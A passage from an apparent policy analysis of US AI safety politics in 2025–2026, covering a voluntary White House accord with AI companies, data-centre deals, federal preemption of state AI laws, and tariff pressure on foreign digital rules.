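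The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California in 2025 is stricter than the voluntary accord. California could hold up OpenAI's restructuring, whereas the White House doesn't seem to have withheld anything from the six companies.

### Did the companies trade safety promises for data centres?

At the same event Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. He said the companies had agreed to win over local opponents by giving money to schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. He suggested that data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations" if the opposition continued. The president was making an exit threat to American communities on the companies' behalf.

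The accord was arguably an exchange. The companies gave Trump a safety announcement five weeks before the midterm elections, and he publicly backed their largest investments. The announcement and the investments were both useful to him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down.

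However, Trump had been supporting data centres for more than a year, so the companies didn't need to make safety promises to get his support. Microsoft and Amazon, the two biggest spenders, did not sign the accord, yet they benefit from faster permits as much as the signatories do.

Trump also already wanted to avoid regulation. Earlier the same day, he had promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", arguing that the United States was in a race with China that had no second place. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

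The accord therefore looks more like an arrangement that suited everyone than a trade. The promise most closely connected to data centres was the money for schools and energy, which bought local consent.

Investment probably mattered in a more general way. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres had sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market, which gave any president a reason not to disrupt that spending. This is close to Lindblom's structural power. The companies also used more ordinary methods of influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund aligned with Trump.

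### What followed

Trump suggested on 29 September that about ten people would oversee the accord. By 4 October he had announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

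The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By the end of the month each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are supposed to stop models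 from entering systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but each company sets its own standards.

The government's checks on this work may be becoming less independent. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were reporting informally to a White House office, at that office's request, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This might help the White House respond faster to an incident, but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish an unwelcome finding about a company the president had just praised.

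### The campaign against state AI laws

The federal government declined to regulate developers and also tried to stop the states from doing so. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to new broadband money, but senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trump returned to the idea in an executive order of 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband funding. In the order, Trump credited his administration's earlier deregulation with bringing in trillions of dollars of investment, making the link between light rules and investment part of the official justification.

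The money comes from a $42.5 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet to places without it. The condition applies only to what states have left after paying for their networks. The US government is using the condition to discourage regulation, whereas Britain and Australia have attached conditions to data centres to get more from investors.

The programme's funding gives Washington little power over California, the state that matters most. California's entire original share was about $1.9 billion, paid once, while its yearly budget exceeds $300 billion. Poorer, rural states would find the money harder to give up, but few frontier developers work there. Such states might still decide not to copy California's law, which would leave developers with fewer laws to follow.

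The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and some other subjects. Under such a law, states could still decide what a data centre pays for power, but not which tests a model must pass. Tiebout's reasoning supports a similar division, but only if the federal government makes some rules of its own.

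### Congress and the courts

An executive order can't cancel a state law. The administration needs Congress or a judge to do that. California's SB 53 was still in force in December 2026.

The administration's lawyers can argue that state AI laws interfere with trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though almost all the pig farms were in other states. The ruling helps California defend SB 53, which also applies to companies based elsewhere that do business in the state. A free speech argument may be more dangerous to SB 53, because the law works mainly by making companies publish information.

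A state that lost broadband money could also sue. Congress approved the money for internet connections, and the Senate had voted down an attempt to link broadband funding to AI laws. A judge might therefore doubt that the president could add such a condition without Congress.

The most serious attempt at a compromise in Congress came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

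This is a clearer bargain than the accord. Companies would accept a legal duty in exchange for a single national rulebook, which many of them want. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by mid-September Congress was still far from agreement and Trump remained opposed to regulation.

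Following the November midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. Democrats could now ask for stronger audits in return for agreeing to override state laws. They would still need Trump's signature or, without it, a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

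Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, and Smith links this to the change in Congress. If Smith is right, investors sold shares because they expected regulation, before anyone had introduced a bill, much as Lindblom's theory predicts. But share prices fall for many reasons, especially after a long boom, and a lower share price doesn't mean a company has cancelled a data centre.

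### Tariffs and digital rules abroad

The United States government can pressure foreign governments by putting tariffs on their exports, which no company can do. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs in response to digital services taxes, fines and other foreign measures that he considered unfair to American companies. He also ordered a review of British and European rules that might restrict speech online.

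The main threats and agreements that followed dealt mostly with the same subjects.

| Date | American action | What it was about | Was it about AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Memorandum threatening tariffs | Digital taxes, fines and online content | Not specifically |
| April 2025 | Objections to the EU's draft code of practice | Duties on general-purpose AI models | Yes |
| June 2025 | End of trade talks with Canada | A digital services tax | No |
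| August 2025 | Joint statement with the EU | "Digital trade barriers", including network fees | Not specifically |
| August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, platform rules and competition rules | No |
| November 2025 | Joint fact sheet with South Korea | Network fees, platform rules and data transfers | No |
| December 2025 | Threat of restrictions on European service companies | Taxes, fines and lawsuits against American companies | No |

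In the joint statement, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network fees, charges that some telecoms companies want large websites to pay for the traffic they generate. South Korea promised more broadly that its rules on network fees and online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. The fact sheet didn't mention South Korea's AI Basic Act, which was due to take effect two months later.

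The memorandum and the phrase "digital trade barriers" are broad enough that Washington could apply them to an AI safety law. The threat to limit chip exports would be especially serious for a country that wants data centres, because American companies design most of the chips they use. In December 2025 the American trade office named Mistral among the European companies it might restrict, so a dispute over platform rules could hurt an AI developer that was not involved in it.

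In April 2025, according to press reports, the US mission to the EU urged the European Commission to abandon or change its draft code for general-purpose AI models. This was the clearest case of American pressure against a safety rule. It may have softened some of the wording, but it didn't stop the code or delay the legal duties behind it.

These trade agreements also included investment pledges, but the money was to go to the United States. South Korea promised $350 billion in return for lower tariffs, and the EU said its companies were expected to invest $600 billion. A government with a large enough market can therefore demand foreign investment without relaxing its own safety rules.

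### How a tariff changes the bargain

A tariff threat, unlike a threat to move a data centre, works just as well against a market-access rule. In the earlier example, the safety rule was worth 20 to Northland, and the company would stay and comply because it earned 400 there. Suppose another government threatens a tariff that would cost Northland 60. If the rule adds more than a one-in-three chance of that tariff, Northland is better off dropping the rule, even though the company would have stayed.

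The cost of a tariff also falls on people outside the AI company. It might hurt Northland's carmakers or steelworkers, who would then have a reason to oppose a rule about AI models. The company loses nothing directly by encouraging the dispute.

Tariff threats have weaknesses of their own. American importers and consumers pay part of the cost, so Washington may be bluffing. It may also impose a tariff whatever Northland does about AI, just as it paused the Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain over other disputes.

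Canada's cancellation of its digital services tax is an example of a government giving way to trade pressure. Trump ended trade talks with Canada over the tax on 27 June 2025. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government said it would cancel the tax so that talks could resume. The demand was public, and the government gave the pressure as its reason. None of the retreats on AI safety in the other cases left such a clear record.

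### Telling tariffs from pledges

If a government drops an AI safety rule after American companies promise data centres, it may be trying to keep the data centres, avoid a tariff or both. The motive can be hard to identify because the same companies would benefit either way, and a trade deal and a set of pledges can arrive together, as they did in Britain in September 2025. A company might also ask Washington to complain about a rule while its own executives talk only about investment.

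Comparing the rule a government changes with the complaints made by American officials and by the investor can help show whether tariffs or the investment pledge led to the change. The American trade office publishes a list of foreign trade barriers every year. If a government removed a requirement on that list that its main investor didn't mind, tariffs would be the better explanation. The pledge would be the better explanation if the government changed only a detail that mattered to one planned data centre and that American officials had never mentioned.

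Pledges from companies that aren't American would help too. ByteDance's project in Brazil is a good example, because the US government has no reason to defend a Chinese company. If Brazil weakened a safety rule that troubled ByteDance but not its American competitors, US tariffs would probably not be the cause. SoftBank's investment in France is less useful, since SoftBank owns part of OpenAI.

Researchers could also compare countries that depend on the American market to different degrees. South Korea sends nearly a fifth of its goods exports to the United States, and Australia roughly a twentieth. If fear of tariffs determined how strictly countries regulate AI, South Korea should be more cautious than Australia. South Korea's AI law is in force, but its fines are very low, while Australia has so far only promised significant penalties. Two countries are too few to draw a conclusion, and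 South Korea set its low fines before Trump returned to office.

Internal government documents would help most if they showed which officials objected. A warning from the trade ministry about car exports would suggest that tariffs influenced the government, while a warning from the investment agency about a particular site would suggest that a pledge did. These documents matter most in Britain, where one of the anonymous Labour sources cited both Trump's election and the wish to stay attractive to AI companies. Only the advice ministers received that winter could show which of the two did more to delay the bill.
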